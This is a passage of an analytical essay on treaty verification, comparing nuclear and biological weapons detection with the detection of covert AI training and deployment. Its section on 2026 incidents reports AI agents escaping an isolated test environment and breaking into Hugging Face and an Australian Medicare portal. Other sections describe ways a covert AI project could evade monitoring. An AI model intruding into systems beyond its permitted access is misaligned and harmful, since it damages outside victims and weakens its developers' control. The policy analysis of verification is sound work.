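Monitors detect 1,365 of the 2,000 programs, or 68 percent, either in production or at deployment. An analyst who knew only the average detection rates, 50 percent in production and 62.5 percent at deployment, and assumed the two were independent would calculate 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or 81 percent. That estimate is too high because nine-tenths of the programs missed in production are careful ones, so monitors catch only 36.5 percent of the missed programs at deployment. If half of those late detections are timely, the chance of timely detection is 59 percent, and the second chance adds nine percentage points rather than the 31 in the analyst's estimate.

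The gap between 81 and 68 percent, or 0.13, is the covariance of the two detection probabilities, which measures how much they rise and fall together from one violator to the next. They can move together because some violators are more careful than others, and also because observers have blind spots that persist from production to deployment. For example, analysts who never considered that Iraq might use calutrons overlooked the purchases for the plant at Tarmiya and then misread the plant itself.

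The covariance can also be negative. Soviet troops hid their missiles expertly at sea and on the roads, then left them in the open. If violators generally concentrated on hiding one stage at the expense of the other, assuming independence would understate the value of a second chance. But Cuba is only one case, and the Soviet mistake there depended on bad advice that a more careful government would have questioned. Observers can weaken the link more dependably by using a different kind of evidence at each stage. People who work in a shed, for example, can see what its roof hides from a satellite.

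### The programs that nobody hears about

The three cases cannot be used to estimate p1 or p2. Observers missed the early opportunity in all three, so the cases cannot show how often observers take it. The cases are also known only because somebody eventually found out. If four out of ten missed programs later came to light, historians would know of only those four, and the rate of later discovery would appear to be 100% instead of 40%.

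Baker accepts that the public would not know about a well-kept nuclear secret, but gives reasons to think few such secrets exist. States want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, and a weapon that nobody knows about provides neither. New leaders also sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. These are reasonable arguments about nuclear weapons, but they are weaker for biological weapons, which a state cannot boast about without admitting that it has broken a treaty.

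The record is also biased in the other direction. Alex Bollfrass, who has compared the Cold War records of several intelligence services, argues in an article for Good Authority that legislatures and journalists investigate failures, while routine correct assessments get little attention. Programs that spies caught early and diplomats quietly ended do not become famous cases. *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2005 study, lists Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland and Sweden among the states that began work toward a nuclear weapons capability and gave it up. The United States had early indications of the work in each case.

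One partial check on selection is to look at programs that came to light in other ways.

**Dimona.** Israel, which had not promised by treaty to forgo nuclear weapons, began building a secret reactor near the desert town of Dimona in the late 1950s. American aircraft photographed the site during construction, but the Eisenhower administration did not recognize it as a nuclear complex until the last months of 1960. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* quotes the historians Avner Cohen and Bill Burr, who write that this was more than three years after Israel signed its secret nuclear agreement with France and two or more years after excavation began. They think discovery a year or two earlier might have ended the project, because Washington could have pressured the suppliers, France and Norway.

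American scientists visited Dimona about once a year from 1961 to 1969, but their hosts kept them out of most of the important areas. According to the National Academies, Israel's refusal to allow meaningful inspections removed any doubt about the site's purpose. Other intelligence services learned less. In 1985 West German intelligence noted press reports that Israel had operational nuclear weapons, but it had not found proof. The next year Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, described the program to a British newspaper.

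The formula overstates the value of early detection. The United States identified Israel's Dimona reactor while it was still unfinished, and Israel built its weapons anyway. Pakistan also built weapons after its program was detected early. According to the National Academies, Washington knew about the program in the mid-1970s and cut off aid in 1977 and 1979, years before Pakistan could make much bomb material.

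**South Africa.** Foreign governments suspected South Africa's intentions in the 1970s, when it developed its own process for enriching uranium. In 1977 a Soviet satellite found an apparent nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and Moscow told Washington. South Africa still built six bombs in the 1980s, all of a simple gun type that fires one piece of uranium into another. It began dismantling them in July 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The government gave the full account of the finished weapons only after dismantling them, when President F. W. de Klerk announced in March 1993 that they had existed.

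IAEA inspectors then had to establish that there were no others. South Africa gave them its historical production records, a list of the people involved and access to any relevant site. They recalculated the enrichment plant's output day by day and found that it matched the declared stock to within 25 kilograms, or about 5 percent. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium enough for a first bomb, so even with full cooperation and a small program, the remaining uncertainty was about one bomb's worth of material.

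The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own program. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a leak, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outside experts argued over that explanation for more than a decade. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the program's institutes, defected to Britain and described the work. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. The accident had produced evidence of the program ten years before the defection, but that evidence was too ambiguous to prove a violation.

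In two of these three programs, the decisive disclosure came from an insider and had little to do with the weapon's deployment. Such disclosures are hard to count on. These cases also give some reason to think that p2 is low for a weapon that its owner can keep in storage.

### When the product is easier to hide than the factory

The National Academies conclude that American intelligence learned of every known nuclear program relatively early, and that a new secret program "very likely would not escape early detection". They attribute this mostly to the size of the production effort. A reactor that makes enough plutonium for about ten bombs a year gives off as much heat as a small city, which infrared sensors on satellites can detect. Even a very compact secret program would need several hundred people, any of whom might talk. Centrifuges are the main exception. A plant with a similar output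 would need about 10,000 of them but would fit into 10,000 square meters and use about as much electricity as a large commercial building.

Finished weapons and stored bomb material are much harder to find, and auditing the owner's accounts helps less than one might expect. In the chapter's example, a state has 100 tons of material, and inspectors can estimate the total to within 2 tons. If the state hid 0.4 tons, inspectors would fail to detect the discrepancy 94 percent of the time. On this basis, the chapter estimates that Russia could probably conceal enough material for several hundred weapons, and Britain, France or China enough for one or two dozen.

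For nuclear weapons, the chance of detecting production (p1) may be high, while the chance of detecting deployment after production was missed (p2) is low. If p1 is 0.9, p2 is 0.2 and half of the detections at deployment come early enough to act on, the second chance adds one percentage point to the probability of catching a violation in time. It adds more when deployment is easy to see, as it was in Cuba.

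The claim of early knowledge in every known case deserves some caution because it leaves out any undiscovered cases and counts general suspicion as success. The chapter says key Iraqi facilities were identified and destroyed during the 1991 war, but the coalition bombed Tarmiya without knowing how Iraq was enriching uranium there. The chapter also concedes that India's 1974 nuclear test came as a surprise, although American officials knew India could carry one out.

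### How often intelligence estimates were wrong

Estimates prepared for governments are a better sample than famous cases, because analysts wrote them before anyone knew the outcome. Bollfrass spent several years collecting such estimates from archives and through declassification requests to compare how accurately American, British, West German and East German intelligence had tracked nuclear programs. He reported in Good Authority that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. This ratio appears to cover all the services he studied. The Americans were the most accurate. By his count, American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while those of the continental services were wrong half the time.

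*Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, his journal article on India and Argentina, shows how he scored intelligence assessments. It uses only complete assessments that an intelligence service or other government body presented to senior leaders, such as American National Intelligence Estimates, and leaves out routine reports on single events. It compares each assessment with what historians now know about the country's intentions and capabilities at the time.

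Some of the misses were serious. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee promised ministers six months' warning of an Indian atmospheric test, and longer for a full-scale underground one. It allowed that India might prepare a simple demonstration in secret, which is close to what India did in May 1974. In August 1972 American intelligence had put the odds of a test in the next several years at "roughly even", but its attention then drifted, and it gave no warning either.

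Argentina's government began building a secret uranium enrichment plant in 1978, and about a dozen people knew of the whole project. Argentina's president announced the plant in November 1983, and none of the earlier assessments quoted in the article mentions it. In 1985 the CIA claimed to have known about it since 1981. A former Argentine official recalled that an American attaché had asked to inspect the site after seeing satellite images, and that his hosts camouflaged everything before he came. If the story is true, the United States had satellite images and an inspector at the site and still may not have learned what the building was for.

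Unambiguous overestimates are a minority in the article, but its account of India does not seem to show a ratio of ten to one. It describes at least five American and British assessments as exaggerating how quickly India could build a bomb or how far it would go. An American estimate of October 1964 also projected that India could have about a dozen weapons by 1970, roughly two decades too early. The ratio presumably comes from Bollfrass's larger collection, and it may depend on how he treated estimates that were only partly right.

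Other research found more false alarms. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines about 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries would seek nuclear weapons. It finds that about 80 percent of the testable ones were correct. An assessment counts as correct if analysts gave an event better-than-even odds and it happened within the stated period, usually ten years, or if they gave it worse-than-even odds and it did not. The study leaves out assessments in which analysts said only that something "could" or "might" happen, about a fifth of the total.

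With the figures in the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, we can separate false alarms from misses. In 1957 and 1958, about 42 percent of assessments were false alarms and about 9 percent were misses. From 1960 to 1966, false alarms fell to about 5 percent, but misses fell only to about 8 percent. Analysts learned to stop predicting bombs in countries such as Canada and the Netherlands, but they did not become noticeably better at recognizing the countries that would try to build them. In both periods, when a country went on to do what an assessment covered, analysts had predicted it a little under four times in five.

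Even in the later period there were only about 13 misses to 8 false alarms, far from ten to one. The results differ partly because this study scores predictions of what governments intended, while Bollfrass also scores judgments of how far they had got. Analysts can overestimate how many countries want a bomb and also underestimate the progress of those building one. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American failures to predict nuclear programs, likewise describes an uneven record with errors in both directions.

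These percentages are not detection probabilities, because most countries never try to build a bomb. A service that always predicted restraint would usually be right but would miss every violator. A service's record with the few countries that do try is a better guide to p1, but there are few such assessments, and many concern the same country. American intelligence made three testable assessments of South Africa, one of which was correct.

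### The more favorable record of verification

Baker reads the history of formal verification more favorably. He divides nuclear agreements into three groups: promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear testing. In each group, he finds that the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure and has detected the few known attempts at serious violation. No country has acquired nuclear weapons while party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The older, weaker IAEA safeguards missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, but each program was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb.

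This evidence is real but limited. A system that caught only half of all violators would catch three in a row one time in eight, so a mediocre system could have a perfect record over a few cases. Baker himself calls the Additional Protocol nearly untested against secret weapons work. The one known exception is Iran, where inspectors took samples at three suspect sites and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Foreign governments had pointed out at least some of those sites.

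The reassuring outcomes under the weaker system also depended a good deal on events outside verification. A war exposed Iraq's program. Israel bombed a building in Syria several years before the IAEA concluded that it had very likely been a reactor. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. Such discoveries add to the chance that somebody finds a program, but a treaty designer cannot arrange them.

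Bollfrass's research supports Baker on one point. According to Good Authority, intelligence assessments tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter, even if inspectors checked only declared sites, because their presence made secret work harder to hide. Inspections may therefore be useful beyond the violations that inspectors find themselves.

### When late detection deters

Verification is also meant to discourage cheating, and the average chance of timely detection can be a misleading measure of how well it does so. Suppose a violator gains G if nobody stops it in time and loses C if somebody does. If P is the chance of timely detection, the violator gains on average from cheating when (1 − P) × G is greater than P × C.

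In the example with careless and careful violators, the average P was 59 percent, but a careful violator knows it is careful and will judge by its own P. If half of late detections are timely for it too, that P is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 23.5 percent. The penalty then has to be more than three times the gain to deter it, compared with more than nine times without the second chance. Late detection adds nine points to P on average, but most of the added risk falls on the violators who are hardest to catch in production, so it does more for deterrence than the average implies. An ambitious government might still accept a careful violator's odds.

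The calculation also treats the gain as fixed, although it usually depends on time. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, the advantage from cheating lasts only until the other side notices and responds with a buildup. The prospect of late detection deters well when the violator must keep the weapon for a long time to benefit from it, or when rivals can take the benefit away afterward. A government that expects to lose an expensive radar before it becomes useful would waste its money by building it. Late detection deters poorly when a short lead is enough, or when nobody is willing to impose a penalty. Iraq kept using poison gas for years after United Nations specialists confirmed its use.

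Expecting to be found out at deployment can make a violator hurry. Suppose a satellite passes over every 30 days, a weapon takes 40 days to install in plain view, and the other side needs 10 days to respond. Detection is timely if it comes in the first 30 days, and one pass always does, so q, the probability of timely detection, is 1. If the violator cuts installation to 20 days without hiding it any better, only a pass in the first 10 days comes soon enough, and q drops to one-third.

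Khrushchev planned to confront Kennedy with an accomplished fact in Cuba. He was counting on the missiles being discovered too late, so the prospect of eventual discovery could not deter him.

However, a violator that hurries also leaves more evidence. Sending missiles on the first ships to Cuba made them harder to disguise, and the National Academies expect even an experienced state to control its radioactive emissions less well in a crash program. Hurrying may therefore lower q and raise p2 at the same time. Which effect is larger depends on the weapon and on how quickly the other side can act.

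Weak verification can also tempt states to cheat even when they would rather comply. Baker points out that a government has a reason to cheat first if it doubts it would detect a rival's violation. This assumes that governments can tell when verification is weak, which is plausible for a treaty that experts on every side have studied closely.

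## Whether the use of a covert AI model would be noticed

The Soviet Union had to bring its missiles in Cuba out of hiding before it could use them, and they could then be photographed. The owner of a secretly trained AI model can start using it the day training ends, in the same building, without moving anything. Whether anyone would notice depends on the first three conditions for relying on a second chance: the use must leave a signature, someone must be looking in the right place, and analysts must interpret the evidence correctly. How far these conditions hold depends mainly on what the owner does with the model.

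### Research, operations and wide use

An owner might keep the model inside the project and use it for research, including research on better AI. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment, meaning that a system is available only to the organization that developed it. They expect AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. The incentive is strong because AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable workers, and a company that automates their work can pull further ahead of its rivals. A secret government project would have the same incentive, and also a good reason to avoid outside users, who would be witnesses.

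A covert model used for research may have no visible deployment stage. The staff who trained it can start giving it tasks on computers they already have, and many of the tasks are small. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project would also need large tests to advance the frontier, which it could run on the cluster it had used for training.

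Operations against outsiders are more likely to be noticed. If the owner uses the model to break into foreign networks, it leaves traces on the victims' computers. The victims, or the security firms and intelligence services that help them, may notice those traces.

Of the ways to use a covert AI model, wide use across an economy or an army is the most like fielding a missile force. It needs far more computing capacity than research does, and it involves thousands of employees, soldiers and suppliers who might talk. But most of them would know little. A clerk who starts getting better answers from familiar office software, for example, cannot tell that the model behind it was trained illegally.

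| Use | What it exposes | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Research inside the project | Little beyond the computing site | The project's own staff, and spies among them |
| Operations against outsiders | Intrusions, and records of them on the victims' computers | Victims, security firms, intelligence services |
| Wide use in an economy or army | New computing sites, many users, unusual performance | Users, suppliers, rivals, satellites |

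Detection also depends on how an agreement defines deployment. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed American and European laws and found that most could be read as using "deploy" to mean more than public or commercial release. A treaty that banned only release would allow research use, so observers would have no violation to detect.

### What a data center shows from outside

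Using the model requires chips, which produce heat. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that computing sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable if nobody has tried to conceal them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. With active concealment, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

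The main clue is cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100-equivalents fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, but they need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100 H100-equivalents, everything fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

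The evidence for the 10-megawatt line is thin. It comes from a single program for recognizing data centers, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real threshold could lie anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites the program found. Even if it found 20 out of 20, its true miss rate could be as high as about one in seven, at 95 percent confidence. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

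High detection rates also do not prevent false alarms. Suppose a program scans a million buildings in a country with one secret data center and wrongly flags one ordinary building in a thousand. Even if it also flags the data center, analysts have about a thousand suspect buildings and need another way to choose among them.

Satellite photographs will not settle many of those cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows that they can reveal cooling equipment, backup generators and the pace of construction, and expose false statements about all three. But they cannot show the chips. The study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may be in existing buildings or in cities, where they can lack a clear signature.

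Electricity records can help if the power company cooperates. A steady load of 10 megawatts is easy to see but not unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that size, and American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines, which draw an average of about 75 megawatts each. Smelters and paper mills also run day and night. A state could avoid the records by generating its own power.

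Another approach is to count chips. Researchers traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest are also traceable, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten sites of 100,000 chips. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is or what it is computing.

### What a hidden site could train and run

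A site with 10,000 H100 chips could perform roughly 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second, assuming each chip performs about 10^15 at a precision commonly used for training and the training run achieves 40 percent of that. The site would need about two months to match the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, estimated at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and a little over six months to match that of GPT-5, estimated at 6.6 × 10^25. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take 10,000 chips about four years but 100,000 chips less than five months. A hidden site with 100,000 chips could therefore have repeated one of the largest training runs of 2025. It would still fall behind if leading developers kept increasing their computing about fivefold a year, the growth rate given in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

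Splitting up the hardware would make it harder to find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates training across many small sites linked by ordinary internet connections, each with no more than 16 H100-equivalents. About 100 sites, costing about $91 million, could match the effective computing used to train GPT-4. But the limited memory at each site would force the developer to train a smaller model than the computing budget called for, and Rahman estimates that a conventional run could produce an equally good model with a little over a third of the computing. Heat and electricity use would not reveal such small sites, and an inspector who found one might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger operation. These results extrapolate from published experiments, and nobody has publicly shown that a project could do this secretly at such a scale.

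If observers missed a site during training, they would probably go on missing it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, says that the same data centers train and run AI systems, and that outsiders often do not know who is using a finished one. The roof and the chillers stay the same when the owner switches from training a model to using it. The electrical load may fluctuate differently, but only someone with detailed power readings from that building could tell.

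Running the model can take less hardware than training it. In some of Rahman's simulations, 16 chips hold a model with 160 billion parameters during training, and training takes more memory than running the model. Even if each copy needed 16 chips, a site with 10,000 chips could run 625 copies at once, each handling several tasks. Together they might do the work of a large research staff, without a new building.

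Underwater data centers are an extreme case of the same problem. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It finds that satellites would be unlikely to detect the cluster's heat except in shallow, calm water, and that hydrophones might pick up its noise without identifying the source. The best time to detect it would be during construction or repairs. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and their movements are traceable in principle. Large training runs also need frequent repairs. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. Repair crews could therefore reveal an underwater cluster during training, but they would probably be needed less afterward, since copies of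 a finished model can run independently and a failure in one need not stop the others. Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely hide its chips underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building.

Wide use is the main exception, because serving millions of people would probably require many more chips, and so more buildings. Epoch AI reports that the largest data centers take around two years and a few thousand workers to build, and are hard to hide because of their cooling equipment. But a state that already had large data centers for permitted models could run the covert model in those.

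### Who noticed when AI agents broke into outside systems

The other trace is what the model does. In 2026 several AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, broke into computer systems outside the companies that had built them. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes several such incidents at OpenAI and other developers. The agents were taking part in tests, not secret missions, but the incidents give some idea of what victims notice.

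In July, OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The breach came to light on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed it, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI writes in its technical report that it detected its models' unexpected behavior and investigated. On 20 July, four days after the disclosure, it concluded that its agents were the likely attackers.

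Nobody in Australia seems to have noticed when an OpenAI agent got into a government portal on 18 June, US time, and read files that were not public. The agent had been asked to research medical spending, and the portal was for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after a review covering billions of past test and training runs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August.

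| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the intrusion | Between 9 and 13 July 2026 | 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia) |
| Who noticed it | Hugging Face; OpenAI also detected unexpected behavior by its models | OpenAI, nearly eight weeks later |
| Who attributed it | OpenAI, on 20 July | OpenAI, by 11 or 12 August |
| When it became public | 16 July | 24 September, Australian time |

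OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. It attributed the month between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Its email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it the next afternoon. They took until 15 September to confirm that the portal had the weakness OpenAI described, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident only nine days after the email arrived. The government had an explicit tip from the company responsible, a much clearer warning than it could expect about a covert model.

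Without OpenAI's records and disclosures, Hugging Face would still have known that someone had broken in. It recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from logs. If these were spread over two and a half days, they came at about five a minute, which might have led Hugging Face to suspect a machine. But it could not have identified the model or its owner from the pace alone. The Australian government would probably have known nothing about the breach of its own systems. According to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why those systems had failed to detect it.

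Some of the earliest evidence was visible only inside OpenAI, where agents caused an outage in an internal software system in early July, days before the intrusion at Hugging Face. The people running a covert project would have similar evidence in their own logs but would not want to publish it.

These incidents may make covert use look easier to notice than it would be. The public knows about them mostly because a company looked for problems and admitted to them. The agents were also trying to complete tests, and their developer had not told them to stay hidden. But a statistics portal is not a fair test of the best defenses, because a government that suspected a rival of using a forbidden model would watch its own most sensitive networks much more closely.

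The incidents also show one way in which AI may be easier to catch than a missile, which stays where its crew puts it. An agent can go somewhere its owner never intended and so expose even a careful project. OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, and it believes the safeguards on its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. A covert project could keep such safeguards on, though it might be tempted to turn them off for the same reason.

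### Telling a forbidden model from a permitted one

Even if a government correctly traced an intrusion to a rival, that would not show the rival had broken an agreement on AI, because human hackers and permitted models can also break into networks. Investigators would need evidence that the intruder had abilities no permitted model had, or evidence linking the intrusion to a particular training run. Evidence of unusual abilities would be hard to interpret, since a good team of people with permitted models might do the same things. Evidence of a link to a training run would usually be inside the rival's AI project.

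Other traces have similar problems. An unexplained jump in a company's productivity or a country's weapons research might raise suspicion, but good management, espionage or luck could also explain it. A smaller model could run on consumer hardware and leave almost no physical trace. A company with millions of lawful customers could run a forbidden model on the same chips that serve them, and an outsider looking at the data center would be unable to tell the two uses apart.

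The last problem is easier to solve if inspectors have access. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose using security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. Inspectors could then check whether a declared data center had run only what its owner claimed. These methods could reveal a forbidden model in use as well as in training, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around them until much more research is done. The methods also would not help with an undeclared data center.

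### Insiders

People who know about a covert model can disclose it during training or after its owner has started using it. Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose rely on such people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments have experience with all three and could introduce them without new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain. Baker and colleagues write that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain, and that interviewing depends on how well those accomplices can lie.

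The chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people know about the project. If each of n people has an independent chance r of disclosing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − r)^n. When r is 0.1 percent, the chance of exposure in a year is about 1 percent for a group of 10, about 5 percent for 50, 39 percent for 500 and over 99 percent for 5,000. These figures are probably too high for a real project, because its leaders would choose people they trusted, and fear of punishment would keep many silent at once.

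Wide use of a covert model would add many potential witnesses, although few might understand what they were seeing. Using it only for research would add hardly any. Scher expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, perhaps all of it, and notes that they are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. If a covert model took over the work of its developers, the project would need even fewer new staff who might talk. But anyone who had helped train the model would still know about it, and some people who accepted a forbidden experiment might object to using the result.

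Scher suggests several ways to encourage insiders to report a secret AI project. Secure, anonymous channels would let them do so, and asylum for whole families would protect those who fled. He also recommends rewards modeled on an American program that pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An international body would have to finance its rewards differently, since a state running a secret AI project might never pay a fine. He also proposes interviewing researchers, and running sting operations to catch those willing to join a covert project and chip owners willing to rent or sell to one.

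A disclosure is more useful if someone can check it, as inspectors in Iraq could check the defector's story. An insider who reported a secret AI model could tell inspectors which building to visit and which records to demand. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a possible precedent because it allows inspections of any site in a member state at short notice, though no member has ever used this right.

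### The case for watching deployment

The best argument for concentrating on deployment starts with improving algorithms, which let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden computing capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as a result, because the sites that matter become smaller and harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. An agreement that relied on catching training would therefore get weaker every year. The effects of using a powerful model would not shrink in the same way. A serious attack on a power grid would be just as noticeable whether the attacker had trained the model on 1,000 chips or 100,000.

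A covert model also gives its owner little advantage until it is used on computers, markets or battlefields that other people can observe, and some of those people will keep records the owner does not control. AI agents may also reveal themselves by accident. Under Nitze's standard, which concerns militarily significant violations, it might be reasonable to tolerate some secret training and concentrate on the uses that could do real harm. Watching those uses would also help against models that were stolen or trained before an agreement came into force, which a search for illegal training would miss.

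This argument is fairly convincing for an army that depends on a forbidden model every day, since many people would be involved and rivals could study how it performed. It is less convincing for secret operations. The Medicare intrusion left traces on a government server, but no one in the government read them until OpenAI sent its email. The argument mostly fails for research inside the project, because the owner could use the model to design better weapons or a better AI model, and outsiders might not see the results until those were finished.

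## Whether detection at deployment would come in time

Discovering that a rival is using a forbidden AI model protects a government only if warning time remains and a response can undo the rival's gain. These are the last two conditions for relying on a second chance, and both are harder to meet for a trained model than for a missile, because the model's owner can use it the day it is finished and can copy it.

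### What a response can still undo

In the historical cases, the remedy was to remove or demolish the missiles, the radar and the weapons center. But a trained model is a file, and one with 160 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 320 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could destroy every chip in the building where they found the model and still not know whether the owner had kept a copy elsewhere.

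An audit would not settle the question either. The IAEA could audit South Africa's uranium because a kilogram of uranium can be in only one place, but copying a model file uses up nothing that an auditor could count, so even a state that had deleted a model would find it hard to prove that it had.

Chips are a better target. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody can develop or deploy AI without computing hardware, which is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is physical. If inspectors shut down the 10,000-chip site described earlier, which could run 625 copies of a model, an owner with another 160 chips in a warehouse could then run only 10 copies. The loss would probably end a project that used the model as a large research staff, but it might not stop one that needed a few copies to look for weaknesses in a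 rival's power grid.

No response can take back what the model has already produced. The owner keeps any weapon designs and knowledge of software flaws the model has produced, much as Iraq kept its trained staff and records after the bombing of Tuwaitha. Better training methods may be the most troublesome output, because they would let the owner rebuild with fewer chips.

A government that cannot undo the gain may be able to match it. Under New START the United States kept spare warheads to do this, and a country that had paused its AI development could restart. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, shows when a threat to restart is credible. Restarting makes sense only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the extra cost and danger of a race. This is true in Gan's main example. In a much more pessimistic case, where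 a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leading country would rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters its rival. The threat becomes credible in that case only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. The numbers are invented, but a government would face the same difficulty if it believed that AI development could kill its own citizens.

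### What a month of delay is worth

If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/4) during a delay of d months. A one-month delay multiplies capability by about 1.2. A four-year delay, roughly the time between the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar and the halt in its construction, allows twelve doublings, or growth by a factor of about 4,000.

The four-month figure is current. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the UK AI Security Institute had estimated 4.2 months for a similar measure in May. But this is the doubling time for the length of tasks that leading, publicly known models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do them. A 4,000-fold increase in task length would not give a model's owner 4,000 times the military power. The trend may not last that long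 either. METR, the research group that developed the measure, considers its results unreliable above 16 hours, and a task 4,000 times as long would take one person more than 30 years.

A covert project would probably also advance more slowly than the open frontier, because it would have fewer chips for experiments and could not buy more without attracting attention. In Gan's model, the pace of research grows with the square root of the computing devoted to it. If the same rule applied to task length, a project with one-hundredth of the frontier's computing would advance at a tenth of the frontier's speed, and its task length would double every 40 months.

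| Delay | Capability multiplied by, if it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 40 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 8 | 1.2 |
| 4 years | 4,096 | 2.3 |

The true rate could be very different from the rates in both columns. A covert project could copy published methods, start from a stolen model, or use its own model to do research, any of which would speed it up. Even a slow project eventually gets ahead if everyone else has stopped.

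### Why a long pause leaves less time

In Gan's model, a follower country is six months behind the leader and draws about four-fifths of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. This help fades as the gap closes, so if the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up instead of six.

If both countries pause their AI development but keep installing chips, a follower that breaks the agreement after a year starts with more computing power and catches up in 8.6 months. If it breaks the agreement after two years, it needs only 5.7 months. By then the time available to detect a secret advance and respond to it has halved, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

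Late detection can use up all of that time. Suppose a secret training run takes six months, and the model is then in use for two months before anyone notices, about as long as OpenAI took to find its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal. If the run began at the start of the pause, four months are left, and if it began a year later, less than three weeks are left. If it began two years into the pause, the follower has already been ahead for more than two months.

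These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. They assume the follower puts its whole research program into the secret effort. A small hidden cluster would need longer, which is the main reason to hope a discovery during use might still come in time.

### The dispute over late detection

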